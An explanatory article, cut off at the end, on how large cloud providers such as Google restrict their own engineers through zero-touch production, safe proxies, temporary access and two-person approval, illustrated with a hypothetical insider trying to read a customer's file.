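# Zero-touch production and two-person approval: how large cloud providers restrict their own engineers

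## How one engineer could reach a customer's data

Zero-touch production and two-person approval are controls that large cloud providers place on their own engineers. Under zero-touch production, engineers change live systems through automation and checked tools instead of by hand. Under two-person approval, a second authorised person must approve each sensitive action. Both controls exist because a provider's staff must be able to repair machines that hold other people's data.

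The large cloud providers, known as hyperscalers, rent computing power and storage in their data centres to much of the world. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Banks, hospitals and governments keep records with them, and AI developers store their models' weights there. Engineers call the live machines and services that serve these customers *production*, as distinct from the systems used for development and testing. A site reliability engineer, or SRE, keeps a production service running.

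### What a production role can do

Google's systems make the clearest example because the company has described them in unusual detail. Its production software runs on Borg, a cluster manager that finds machines with room for a program and starts it there. Borg runs Search, Maps and YouTube. According to Google Cloud, it runs more than four billion containers a week, which are programs packaged with what they need to run. One cluster can have tens of thousands of machines, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes how the company checks software before running it.

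At that scale, the identity a program runs under matters much more than the machine it is on. Google calls this identity a production role or service identity. When Borg starts a job (a program plus its settings), it gives the job cryptographic credentials for the role. The job presents them whenever it requests something from another service, and that service checks whether the role has permission. The credentials prove which role the job has, but not who wrote the program or why.

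People can belong to a role too. According to a Google paper on protecting its production services, last updated in June 2024, a member of a production role on Borg can read, write or delete the data that the role owns, and can run code with the role's authority. A member of the role behind a file store can therefore do anything the file store can do. Google (2019) wrote that trusting such an identity means trusting "any of its privileged human users transitively". If twenty SREs belong to the role, the customer depends on all twenty, and on nobody having stolen any of their logins.

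A provider cannot easily take everyone off the list, because its SREs have to fix the service when it fails. Google says its staff may also need customer data (the data that customers and their users provide through their accounts) to handle a support request, fix an outage or broken tool, respond to a legal demand, or investigate fraud or abuse. A support agent helping with a lost storage bucket may see only the bucket's name, while an engineer recovering a service after an outage may use tools that reach the data directly.

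Google's SREs seem once to have had very wide access. In 2010 an unnamed former Google SRE told the website Gawker, as quoted by Silicon UK, that SREs had "unfettered access" to users' accounts on the services they oversaw. This claim comes from a single source, quoted secondhand, and describes Google as it was in 2010.

### Malice, stolen accounts and honest mistakes

The remark followed Google's firing of a software engineer whose job was to maintain and troubleshoot its sites. Gawker alleged that he had looked into the accounts of four teenagers he knew through a technology group. Google confirmed to the press that he had broken its privacy policies but declined to confirm the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users*. If Gawker was right, he acted maliciously, because he knowingly misused access he really had. Curiosity is only one possible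 motive. *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter by Adkins, Huska and Barnason in a Google book on secure systems, adds money, ideology, revenge and vanity, and describes a hypothetical engineer who resents a performance review and plants a backdoor that steals user data. In another hypothetical case, a stranger threatens an SRE's family to get encryption keys, and the SRE, who is hardly malicious, hands them over.

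An attacker can gain a loyal engineer's access by stealing the engineer's account. Microsoft (2023) reported that a hacking group it tracks as Storm-0558 had taken over a Microsoft engineer's corporate account some time after April 2021. Whoever controls such an account can send requests under the employee's name and with the employee's permissions, at least until the requests look suspicious.

Operators can also destroy a customer's systems by mistake. In early 2023 Google operators used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left one field blank. The system defaulted to a fixed term of one year. When the term ended in May 2024, the system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper got no warning because Google sent such warnings only for deletions that a customer had requested. Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work and relied on backups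 that the deletion had not affected. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) adds that the operators had followed internal control protocols and that the effect of the blank field was unknown at the time.

Strictly, an insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose account an outsider has taken over. Adkins and her co-authors also include accidents. It is practical to treat all three together because a control acts on a request, and the request can look the same whatever the cause. If no single person can delete a customer's storage, the same rule stops an angry engineer acting alone, a thief with one login, and a tired engineer who has typed the wrong name. Google makes this argument for its own software check, which limits what one person can do whether the cause is malice, a compromised account or access granted by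 accident. In *Deploying Code*, another chapter of the same book, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues give equal weight to a well-meaning engineer who builds a program from unreviewed code and an attacker who uses a stolen account to install a doctored one.

A control may not work equally well against all three. An engineer who makes a mistake isn't trying to evade controls, whereas a malicious engineer is and knows the system from the inside. An outside attacker may know less but may have access to several accounts at once, which Spradlin and colleagues list among the limits of code review.

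### When access is unilateral

Google calls access *unilateral* if someone can gain it "without any approval from another authorized individual". It allows no unilateral access to the services most critical to its security, such as those that manage identities and permissions, except through an emergency route for when Google has locked itself out.

An engineer has unilateral access if the system would let her reach a customer's data without asking anyone, even if she always asks a colleague first out of courtesy.

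An engineer could file a request from one account and approve it from a second account of his own. The log would show two names, but the access would still be unilateral, because the definition counts individuals and he is only one. This known attack on code review appears in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard for protecting software on its way from author to user, which draws on Google's internal practice. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, extended the standard to writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA also describes a less obvious variant, in which the second account is automated. Many organisations let automated accounts submit or approve changes, so an engineer who controls one as well as his own account can supply both halves of a two-person approval.

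If a manager files the request and orders a subordinate to approve it, the access is still not unilateral under the definition, because a second authorised individual had to approve it. But Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege* that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk", and they judge an approval system to be of little value unless people can say no. The definition doesn't address whether the second person is free to refuse. SLSA's rule for the two-account case is that no actor may "control or influence" more than one account with review privileges. Read broadly, that would cover the manager too, although the examples given with it are about spare accounts and robots. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* acknowledges that an organisation's intent is hard to define, so the standard uses approval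 by two authorised representatives as an approximation.

If an engineer can click a button and join a production role for one hour without anyone else's approval, that engineer has unilateral access for the hour. The time limit reduces the number of people who hold dangerous powers at any moment and gives auditors a record of who held them when. But it doesn't stop the engineer from copying a file, which takes seconds. Barrett and colleagues treat temporary access and second-person approval as separate controls, which a company can use together or separately.

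Access is unilateral unless someone else approved the particular action or a particular, limited grant of access. Somebody presumably approved an engineer's permanent membership in a role, perhaps years ago, but that approval doesn't count. If it did, hardly any access in any company would be unilateral, and the term would not be useful.

### Two routes into a running service

Google names administrative access and the software supply chain as the two main ways to gain access to a production service. Mara, a hypothetical SRE on a file-storage service, could try both to get a merger agreement that a law firm keeps there. The service runs under a role called filestore-prod. For now, we assume that her employer has none of the controls described in later sections: a second approver, limited tools in place of direct access, and a check on what software may run.

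By the administrative route, Mara uses the powers that SREs have for maintenance. If she is a member of filestore-prod, she can simply read the file, because the role owns the data. Encryption on the disks does not stop her. The service has to be able to decrypt the file in order to hand it to the law firm, and she is acting as the service. (It would be different if the firm had encrypted the file itself before uploading it and kept the key.)

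She could also open a shell, an interactive session in which she types commands directly on a machine where the service is running, usually over a protocol called SSH. A shell lets her run any code she likes, in a way that is hard to audit. According to Google, she could then change the behaviour of a running task, steal credentials, or use credentials to keep access for later, among other things. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, an account that logs in as the user a web server runs under, in order to update a settings file, can also stop the server permanently, start a different program in its place, or read any data the server can read.

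By the supply chain route, Mara never touches the file. The software supply chain is the series of steps by which engineers write, build, test and deploy a program, and she uses it to make the storage service fetch the file for her. She writes a few lines that send a copy of anything in the law firm's folder to an address she controls. There are several places to slip them in:

- She can submit them to the shared source code, buried in a dull-looking change, and wait for the next release.
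- She can leave the shared code alone, build a doctored version on her own workstation and deploy that.
- She can leave the program alone and alter its configuration, for instance by switching on a debugging feature meant only for tests, if that feature happens to expose files.

Whichever she picks, Borg starts the job as filestore-prod and gives it that role's credentials, so the program has every permission it needs when it reads the agreement.

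This route is slower, but it is open to more people. On Borg, only those responsible for a service, typically its SREs, can deploy jobs under its identity. Someone who only contributes code to the service can't, but doesn't need to, because the routine release will put their change into production. The maliciously altered program also keeps running without further action from its author, and it can copy a thousand customers' files as easily as one customer's.

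Mara can still reach the law firm's file if her employer closes only one of the two routes. If it closes the administrative route, no person belongs to any role and no one has a shell. But the storage service must still read the file when the law firm requests it, so the service's role keeps its permissions, and Mara's code gets them at the next release. If the employer instead closes the supply chain, a colleague reviews every change and nothing unreviewed can start. Mara can then read the file as a member of the role, without changing the approved program. If she has a shell, she can also alter the program after it has passed its checks.

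One route can also lead to another. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, from an earlier version of the standard, describes a build system whose on-call engineers can log in to the build machines to debug them. An attacker with that access changes a build while it is in progress, so the resulting program differs from the clean source code that the reviewers read. Here administrative access to one system gave the attacker a way into the supply chain of another. Conversely, the supply chain can lead to direct access. Spradlin and colleagues list a change to a storage bucket's access list as a threat. An access list is configuration, so Mara could send a harmful edit through the supply chain to give herself access, then read the data directly.

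She can also start with any other role that has permission to read from the file store, or with the service that decides which roles have which permissions. To stop her, an employer has to close both routes for each of those identities as well.

Anyone who can touch the hardware has a third way in. Data centre technicians have to open and repair the machines, and Google plans for an adversary who starts with physical access to a machine and works up to attacking the software running on it. Mara works at a desk in another city, so she would need a technician's help.

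## Zero-touch production: replacing direct access with automation and limited tools

Mara's administrative route depended on two powers: she belonged to the file store's production role, and she could open a shell on its machines. Zero-touch production is meant to take both away from her and give her software that does the same work within limits. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by two Google engineers responsible for Borg's reliability, state it as a rule. Every change in production must happen in one of three ways:

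- Automation makes the change, with no person involved.
- Software checks the change before it takes effect.
- A person makes the change through an audited emergency route.

Much of the reason for restricting direct access is to prevent ordinary mistakes. In one of the talk's scenarios, an SRE wants to stop a service in a cluster that has no user traffic, but mistypes the cluster's name and stops the service in one that is serving users. In another, an SRE writes a quick script to reboot some servers and delete old data. Nobody reviews it, a wildcard matches too much, and the script runs on every machine at once. The talk also includes a malicious SRE who brings a service down.

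The rule covers only changes, so taken literally it would let Mara read the merger agreement. But Czapiński and Wolafka count access to user data among the powers a malicious engineer could abuse, and the tools they describe also restrict reading. Google uses a separate name, No Persons or NoPe, for the controls that remove people's access to production. These controls overlap with zero-touch production because both rely on the same kind of tool.

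### Neither zero trust nor full automation

Zero-touch production is easy to confuse with zero trust networking, which Google also practises. Barrett and colleagues define the latter as networking in which a user's network location grants no privileges. Plugging a laptop into a socket in a company conference room gives no more access than connecting from elsewhere on the internet. Access depends instead on information about the user and the device.

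If Mara connects from a café on a company laptop with her own login, a zero trust system should let her in, because she is who she says she is. If she belongs to the file store's role, she can read the agreement. Zero-touch production limits what she can do after the system has correctly identified her. A company could adopt either approach without the other.

Despite the name, two of the three permitted ways to change production involve people. An engineer who starts a change by pressing a button on a checked tool is following the rule, while some automation breaks it. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering, describes five stages in automating a database failover, the move from a failed main copy to a working one. At the first stage, an engineer does it by hand. At the last, the database notices the problem and fails over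 by itself. An early stage between them is a script that an engineer keeps in a home directory. If the engineer runs that script over SSH and nothing checks it, it carries the same risk as the wildcard scenario in the talk, and the damage could happen faster.

### Automation with limited powers

In the most thorough form of automation, an engineer describes the state that production should be in, and software works out the changes. *Prodspec and Annealing* (Palatin and Beyer, 2021) explains how Google does this with two systems. Prodspec holds the description of a service, including which jobs it runs, in which clusters, and with which database. Annealing repeatedly compares that description with production and corrects any difference when it is safe to do so. If Mara edits the file store's description to add a third cluster, Annealing starts the job there. By the end of 2021, a large part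 of Google's production worked this way, with hundreds of changes per second. Some areas, such as batch processing, still used step-by-step workflows.

Mara can still affect production, but now through a configuration file that a colleague can review before it takes effect. Some of the risk has moved from administrative access to the software supply chain.

Automation that can change anything is at least as dangerous as an engineer who can. Google therefore gives each automated system authority over only the resources it manages. In the example from Barrett and colleagues, the over-powerful web server login is worse when it belongs to automation that manages every server, because one bug could stop them all at once. They suggest that a separate system sign the settings, so that an attacker who takes over the system that distributes them can't use it to send settings of his own.

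Google also makes critical systems consult a separate safety check before they act. In Czapiński and Wolafka's example, the check blocks an attempt to stop a service that is still configured to receive user traffic. This would catch the mistake of the SRE who mistyped the cluster's name. The check can also prevent several systems from rebooting much of the fleet at the same time, or freeze all changes during an outage.

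Google has had a central service of this kind since 2009, according to Perot and Schulman (2018). Their *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* describes an engineer who tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure. The machines belonged to Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of popular material close to users. A faulty query selected every machine in the network, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand.

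A system that wants to act tells the safety service what it would affect and what it intends to do. The service looks up the constraints that apply, evaluates them and returns a yes or no with a reason. It approves only if every constraint passes. Perot and Schulman give these examples:

- At most 1% of a data centre's load balancers, which spread incoming traffic, can go for decommissioning in an hour.
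- At most 5% of a data centre's content delivery machines can be rebooting at once.
- A machine can reboot only if no virtual machines are running on it.
- Nothing can disturb Google Web Search if its on-call engineer has recently received an alert.
- Upgrades to network switches stop if recent upgrades have broken switches.

Engineers can temporarily override a constraint, for instance to install an urgent security patch faster than usual. Anyone who can do this can also switch off the protection the constraint provides, so override access needs guarding like any other privilege.

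The first two constraints limit how much can change in a given period or at once. Even when the automation is wrong, the mistake reaches only part of production before someone notices. Barrett and colleagues recommend building the rate limiter separately from the automation it restrains, so that a bug in the rollout software would probably not affect the limiter too. Each machine would accept a change only with a signed token from the limiter.

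These protections work regardless of who makes the request. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, applies the same principle to AI agents and people, requiring tools to be "incapable of single-handedly taking down production". But someone can steal data without disrupting the service, as Mara would by reading one agreement. A rate limit would slow her down if she tried to copy a thousand customers' files, but any limit that let engineers do their work would probably let her read one. Stopping her requires limits on what she can request.

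### From a shell to a short list of actions

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests a system accepts. A shell gives engineers a very large API, but according to Barrett and colleagues, they mostly use it for well-defined jobs such as installing a package, changing a settings file or restarting a program.

There are several ways to let an engineer update a web server's settings without giving her full access to the server. For example, a small change to the SSH setup can tie her key to one script, which accepts a new settings file, checks that it is sensible and restarts the server. She can't do anything else with that key. If the system logs the file, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, the log records essentially the whole action.

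For many different tasks, a purpose-built program that accepts a few kinds of request works better than separate scripts, which become awkward. Google calls such programs *narrow APIs* and prefers them wherever a team can specify its commands in advance, as in a written playbook. Someone could still take over the web server by sending a malicious settings file through a narrow API, but they wouldn't also get access to the rest of the machine.

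Engineers can't always predict which commands they will need, especially when something fails in a new way. For those cases Google uses *safe proxies*, intermediaries that check an engineer's command against policy and run it for her if it is allowed.

### Stopping a job through the Tool Proxy

Google's book on secure systems gives a worked example called the Tool Proxy. Google's engineers do most administrative work with command-line tools, some of which can shut down a server. Adding logging and approval to each tool separately would be difficult and time-consuming, so Google put one proxy in front of them all.

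The example's policy covers Borg's command-line tool. Members of the admin group can run the latest version, with any parameters, after someone in the admin-leads group approves the command. Suppose Mara is in the admin group and wants to stop a job.

1. On her workstation, she types the usual Borg command to kill the job, with the name of the proxy tool and the proxy's address in front of it. This sends a remote procedure call, a request from one program to another over the network.
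2. The proxy logs the request, and goes on to log each check it makes.
3. It consults the policy and confirms that Mara is in the admin group.
4. Because the policy requires approval, the proxy waits for someone in admin-leads to authorise the command.
5. If that person approves, the proxy runs the command and waits for it to finish.
6. It sends back what she would have seen if she had run the command herself: the output, any error messages and a code showing whether it worked.

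Mara has stopped the job without opening a session on a production machine, and there is a record of who requested what and who approved it.

This policy allows any Borg command, so nearly all the protection comes from the approver. Google's more recent account of its production services describes proxies with a predefined set of commands, where harmless ones, such as listing how much computing power a job uses, can run without approval. "Access through a safe proxy" can therefore mean very different amounts of access, and a customer would have to see the policy to know how much it allows.

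The proxy would not constrain Mara if she could connect directly to the server, so Google configures the servers to accept administrative actions only from the proxy and to refuse direct connections except in emergencies. The servers have to enforce this rule because a malicious engineer would ignore an instruction to use the proxy. An access control list on the target system also specifies which kinds of caller can make which requests.

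A proxy brings weaknesses of its own. Google acknowledges five, with these answers:

| Weakness | Google's answer |
|---|---|
| It costs money and effort to run. | No specific remedy, though Google considers a proxy potentially cost-effective for an existing system. |
| If the proxy or something it depends on fails, engineers lose their way in. | Run several copies, and make sure every dependency has a service-level agreement and an emergency contact. |
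| Someone may write the access policy wrongly. | Provide templates, or generate settings that are secure by default. |
| An attacker may take over the central machine. | Forward the caller's identity with each request, and run nothing under the proxy's own role. |
| Engineers may resist and want to connect directly. | Work with them to make sure they can get in during an emergency. |

Google's answer about a compromised proxy is the least complete. It means that the proxy doesn't hold a master key, which is valuable. But the servers accept requests only from the proxy, and if they also rely on it to identify the caller, an attacker who controls it could impersonate anyone. The protection depends on the servers verifying the caller's identity independently, which Google's short explanation doesn't cover.

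The people who run the proxy also matter. Czapiński and Wolafka's diagrams show them as a separate group, the proxy SREs, alongside the service's own SREs. In their talk, they call user data only "partially protected" at the stage where the service's SREs can reach it through a proxy without approval, and fully protected only once proxies and a second person's approval cover both the service and its data.

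### How Google withdrew the shell

Google once managed its machines over SSH. Engineers preparing new clusters wrote free-form SSH scripts to distribute software and start services, which saved time at first but became hard to maintain. After Borg arrived, most staff no longer needed to access the machines running their programs. Engineers still kept shell access for debugging, for teaching newcomers how the layers of the system fit together, and in case a disaster made the more sophisticated tools unavailable.

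Google first brought this access under central control. Ordinarily, each machine holds its own list of the keys or users it admits, and changing the list means updating the machine. *Announcing HIBA* (2021) describes a replacement, Host Identity Based Authorization. A certificate authority, which signs digital credentials, holds one policy for all machines. An engineer asks it for a grant, such as permission to log in to certain hosts in Seattle. If the policy allows this, the authority includes the grant in the certificate it signs for her. Each machine also has a certificate, which lists properties such as its location. When she connects, a small program on the machine checks her grant against these properties and admits her if they match. The machine doesn't need its own list of names, and the method still works in some emergencies because the engineer's certificate already contains the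 grant.

Google also began to log SSH attempts on both the target machine and a central proxy, and to feed the commands into systems that scan for malicious behaviour. It saw this as a step towards removing the shell, because detection comes after the fact and attackers can evade it. Barrett and colleagues explain that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many tools that record shell sessions, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to follow, for example when one connection carries several sessions at once.

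Google then removed shell access to production machines, and to programs running on Borg, for most of its personnel. It described this as done in June 2024, but didn't say when it finished or how many people "most" covers. It gave narrow APIs to teams that had used SSH for a fixed set of commands, and a version of the safe proxy to teams with less predictable work. In this version, a small program on each machine runs commands only when they come from a trusted proxy operated by a security team. The proxy can evaluate a command based on its arguments, the stated reason and how often similar commands have run, and can require a colleague's approval.

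A few low-level infrastructure teams can still open shells in production with someone else's approval, because some faults are too complex to debug through a proxy. Developers can also open shells on test machines that don't run production services. Mara, who runs a storage service, can no longer open a production shell and explore, and has to name the command she wants to run.

### An order of preference for SREs

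*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes how this works from the engineer's side. Beekley and Bird belonged to the group that looks after Google's corporate and cloud security services, and cautioned that other teams might work differently. Engineers in their group had to consider four methods in order and use the first that could do the job.

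The team first automated the task of updating several networking services with the addresses of newly installed machines. Doing this by hand would have been slow and prone to error, so the team built a pipeline that finds new machines and makes the updates. The machines take several days longer to become available, but the team accepted this delay for the sake of consistency.

If automation couldn't do the whole job, the engineer used a tool that guided her through it. For example, one of the team's release tests required a person to press a physical button on a security device, so the team built a tool that starts the test, waits for the press and lets the tester approve the release. This takes the tester a few minutes.

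If no tool supported the change, the engineer could send a colleague the exact command and a reason for running it. If the colleague approved, the engineer could run that command once. The team used this method to replace a few sets of credentials that crossed several teams' systems. Automating the task would have saved perhaps a couple of hours a year, which didn't justify the engineering work. The method doesn't quite fit a rule that calls for checks by software, because a person judges the change. The software ensures that the engineer runs only what her colleague saw.

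As a last resort, engineers could bypass the other methods, but only when an incident couldn't wait, no working tool could make the change, and the approval system wasn't working. A separate team followed up on every bypass.

Beekley and Bird said that nobody on their team had standing, unilateral access to production. They thought manual work would never quite disappear, because engineers have limited time to write automation and can't foresee everything an incident will require.

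Their team began to enforce this order at the start of 2022 and reported that its manual production access had fallen by half compared with the previous year. This figure covers the third method, commands that a colleague had approved, so it doesn't show that unilateral access halved. They gave no absolute numbers, and a drop from 10 requests to 5 would mean much less than a drop from 1,000 to 500. The year wasn't over when they spoke, and having fewer incidents would also have reduced the count. The result is encouraging but limited evidence that one motivated team could move work into better tools.

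### What Google's numbers measure

Czapiński and Wolafka reported that zero-touch production could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of "all outages in scope", which is Google's best-known figure for its benefit. Engineers defined which outages were relevant, examined a sample of postmortems (the reports that teams write after an outage) and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka added that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adoption, but gave neither sum.

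It is unclear which outages the 13% is a share of. Google's book gives it as a share of all "Google-evaluated outages", which might be a broader group than the outages in scope, and neither account gives the sample size or the criteria for including an outage. "Prevented or mitigated" also combines outages that would never have happened with ones that would have ended somewhat sooner. The engineers were judging in hindsight what a control would have done, which is difficult even for people with no stake in the answer. The estimate is plausible, since mistyped commands and runaway scripts do cause outages, but rough. It also doesn't cover data theft that causes no outage, because such a theft wouldn't be in the sample.

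The same talk explains why access becomes more dangerous as a company grows. Its calculation assumes that a healthy on-call team has two people on duty at a time, each for a third of the time. That takes six people, plus one spare, at each of two sites, or 14 in all. If 100 services each have such a team, 1,400 SREs have potentially dangerous access.

Now suppose that each SRE has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that leads to a major outage. The chance that one SRE avoids it is 0.999. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* SREs all avoid it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one major outage is:

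1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 1.4% for 14 SREs and about 75% for 1,400. Halving the number of people with access, to 700, would reduce it to about 50%.

The 0.1% is an illustrative assumption, and the talk doesn't tie it to a period such as a year. It's also doubtful that engineers make mistakes independently, because they share tools and playbooks, and one misleading instruction could lead many of them to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where either everyone makes the mistake or nobody does, the chance of an outage stays at 0.1% no matter how many engineers there are. Real mistakes fall somewhere in between, so if the 0.1% were right, the true figure for 1,400 engineers would be lower than 75%. Still, a small individual risk adds up when many people can each cause a disaster.

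The 75% applies to honest mistakes, not malicious insiders. Nobody has shown that 0.1% is the right rate for malice or stolen accounts. The formula also assumes that each person's risk is independent, but one phishing campaign can capture several logins. Removing people's direct access still helps against account theft, because an attacker who needs only one account with direct access has more to choose from when 1,400 people have that access.

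The calculation also suggests why smaller companies may reasonably have other priorities. *The Path to Zero Touch Production* (McCarthy, 2024), a talk for security staff at companies that run on Amazon's cloud, describes a gradual path. With fewer than 10 or 20 engineers, everyone typically has full administrative access. By about 500, McCarthy expects more specific roles and temporary access, with shell access starting to become a separate privilege. Zero-touch production comes last. McCarthy recommends it as a long-term aim but considers it "rarely your highest ROI for security", meaning that the same money usually buys more protection elsewhere. It is easier to justify for a provider with thousands of engineers and other people's data, because many more mistakes are possible and each can do much more harm.

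## Two-person approval and temporary access

Better tools reduce how often engineers need dangerous powers, but don't eliminate the need. A few Google teams still open production shells, and some commands available through Google's proxies can delete data. For these cases Google uses multi-party authorization (MPA), which requires at least one other authorised person to approve an action or a grant of access before it takes effect. When MPA requires only one approver, it is two-person approval.

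Banks use the same idea for safe-deposit boxes that open only with two keys, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. The computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out in 1973 that it applied to computers too, and by 1975 the field called it separation of privilege. If access takes two keys, one accident, one deception or one disloyal person is not enough to expose the data. Separation of privilege is broader than MPA, because a program or another organisation could hold the second key. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government catalogue, uses the terms dual authorization and two-person control for the case where two authorised people must give approval.

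That wording leaves unclear whether the requester counts as one of the two. Google regards code review as a form of MPA, and SLSA's *Source* gives an explicit rule for code. A change written by a trusted person, meaning someone the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, needs review by one other trusted person, and a change written by anyone else needs review by two. Google treats an SRE who requests production access like a trusted author, so the request needs only one other person's approval.

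### Controls that look similar

Multi-factor login requires one person to prove her identity in more than one way. If Mara needs both her password and a physical security key to sign in, a thief who has only the password can't get in. But multi-factor login doesn't require anyone else to review what Mara plans to do.

Google lists the two controls separately among the conditions its staff must meet to access customer data. An engineer has to be on the relevant access list, use a trusted device, sign in with a security key, and go through a tool that evaluates her stated reason, role and context. She also needs approval from another qualified employee "if required by the tools". Elsewhere in the same document, Google says without qualification that staff can't access customer data without another individual's approval. Both statements can be true only if every tool that reaches customer data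 requires approval, and Google doesn't say whether they all do.

Separation of duties means giving different jobs to different people. NIST's definition, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, includes the rule that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audits. An administrator who quietly gives himself access then can't erase the record of it, but he can still act alone within his own job. Two engineers with identical jobs can approve each other's requests, which is MPA without separation of duties.

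A quorum is a more general form of two-person approval, in which any *m* of *n* named people must agree. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this as a product for customers to use on their own accounts. In an example from AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, a team has five approvers and a threshold of three. A protected operation waits for the third approval and then runs automatically. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* adds that a request expires after 24 hours and that a missing response counts as a refusal. A higher threshold makes collusion harder, because a dishonest requester needs more accomplices, but it also makes delay more likely. The team in the example can still act when two approvers are away, but if it required all five approvals, one absence would block every protected operation.

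In a review after the fact, the reviewer can see what the engineer actually did and look for patterns across many requests. If Mara has already copied the merger agreement, though, the review can catch her but can't recover the document.

### One request for access on demand

Google uses both approval and later review for what it calls *access on demand*. Engineers now have *eligible membership* in a production role instead of permanent membership. They get the role's powers only after they request them and someone approves.

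Suppose Mara is an eligible member of filestore-prod, the file store's role. One night, customers in one cluster start getting errors when they open files, and none of her tools can fix the problem.

1. Mara requests temporary membership of filestore-prod.
2. She gives a business justification. For sufficiently sensitive services this must refer to an ongoing production emergency, so she enters the incident's number.
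3. Another authorised person reviews the request and approves or refuses it.
4. If that person approves, Mara becomes a member of the role for a limited time, typically less than a day.
5. While she works, Google monitors the grant and what she does with it, partly to detect compromised accounts.
6. When the time runs out, her membership ends and she is merely eligible again.
7. If the role is one of Google's most sensitive, someone then audits the grant by hand. One purpose is to work out which new tool would make such a grant unnecessary next time.

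Google compares access on demand to sudo, a Unix command that lets a user run commands with another user's permissions. Unlike sudo, access on demand always requires a reason and a second person.

Temporary access provides most of its benefit when there is no emergency. All 14 site reliability engineers on a team might be eligible for a role while none of them has active access. A thief who steals an engineer's login at such a time can't use the role to read customer files without citing an emergency and persuading a colleague to approve the request. Mistakes also do less damage, because a command typed into the wrong window will fail if the engineer doesn't have permission to run it.

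During the grant, however, she has all of the role's permissions, which give her access to the merger agreement as well as the broken cluster. Google mainly addresses this by making grants uncommon. It reports that safe proxies largely eliminate the need for grants, and that grants are "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles, but it gives no number.

Barrett and colleagues point out that companies can also schedule temporary access, for instance by giving it to engineers while they are on call. Engineers then don't have to request access in the middle of the night, but each of them has it for the whole shift, whether or not anything breaks.

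### Checking the reason

Software would have trouble checking a reason that Mara typed herself, such as "fixing storage problem", so Google uses *structured justification*, a reference to a record in another system, such as a bug, an incident or a customer's support case. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a support agent who looks up a customer's payment details. If the agent has to cite a case number, software can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened that case, and an agent who is just curious about a neighbour has no case to cite.

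A company where support staff can see every customer's records can restrict this access in stages. It can first require agents to have an open ticket, then limit them to the customer on that ticket, and finally to particular data about that customer, for a limited time and with the customer's approval.

How much a reference proves depends on who created the record. A support case is fairly good evidence, because the customer opened it. An incident number is weaker evidence if engineers can open incidents themselves. Even a real incident shows only that something is wrong with the file store. Mara could wait for a real outage, cite it truthfully, and read the merger agreement while she has access. Software can confirm that the incident exists and concerns the right service, but the approver has to judge whether she needs the whole role to fix it.

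### Approving a command or approving a role

Jonas, a hypothetical colleague who is on call with Mara, could receive either of these requests about the outage:

- Mara wants to join filestore-prod for eight hours, because of errors in cluster B.
- Mara wants to run one command, which moves the file store's traffic from cluster B to cluster C, because of errors in cluster B.

Jonas learns from the request to join the role who wants access, for how long and why, but not what they will do with it. If he approves, Mara can move the traffic, but she can also delete a customer's files, start a program of her own or read the merger agreement. In effect, he is deciding whether he trusts Mara and whether the request really came from her.

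When an engineer asks to run a command, the approver can work out most of the result in advance. He can check that cluster B is the one with errors and that cluster C has room for the extra traffic. He might also notice if she has typed the wrong cluster letter. If she wants to read the merger agreement, she has to send him a command that reads it. If he approves the command to move traffic, she can run only that command.

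This advantage disappears if the command is vague. If Mara asks to run a script called fix-storage, Jonas has to read the script to know what he is approving. Barrett and colleagues expect approvers to be much more confident of what they are authorising when the action goes through a narrow API.

The approval must also cover only what the approver saw. SLSA's rules for code review are a useful model. If the author changes the code during the review, someone must review the new version. An approval applies in one context, so code approved for one branch of a project needs another review before it moves to a different branch. The system must also show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. If a production tool followed the same rules, Mara couldn't get approval to stop a job in a test cluster and then use it to stop one that was serving customers.

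Approving a role is a weaker control than approving a specific command, but it is useful when something fails in a way that nobody foresaw and there may be no suitable command to approve. Barrett and colleagues consider broad approval a valuable mechanism for such emergencies. A provider that promises a second person's approval for all access could mean either kind of approval, and a customer should ask which.

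### Confirmation on a separate phone

MPA relies on the two approvals coming from two different people. An attacker who controlled both Mara's and Jonas's computers could send a request as Mara and approve it as Jonas. Barrett and colleagues consider this a key weakness of MPA in large organisations, because everyone uses similar, centrally managed workstations. An attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several or all of them.

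The usual remedy is to give each engineer two computers, one for email and the web and a better-protected one for production. In the experience of Barrett and colleagues, people end up wanting the same features on both. Maintaining a second fleet for a limited number of users is also expensive, and the incentive to do it fades once managers turn their attention elsewhere.

An alternative is *three-factor authorization*, or 3FA, in which the person who made a request confirms it on a hardened phone. When an engineer sends a risky command from a workstation, the production service won't act until it has a cryptographically signed approval from a separate 3FA service. That service shows the request on the engineer's phone and issues the approval if the engineer confirms. A phone is somewhat easier to protect than a workstation, and people tend to tolerate stricter limits on it, such as a short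 list of permitted apps.

Despite its name, 3FA is a check on a particular command, not a third step in logging in. Mara confirms the command herself, so she has a chance to notice if malware on her workstation sends a different one. But 3FA doesn't help if she is the attacker, because nobody else confirms the command.

| Threat | MPA alone | 3FA alone |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious insider | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
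| One compromised workstation | Stops it | Stops it |
| A compromised fleet of workstations | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |

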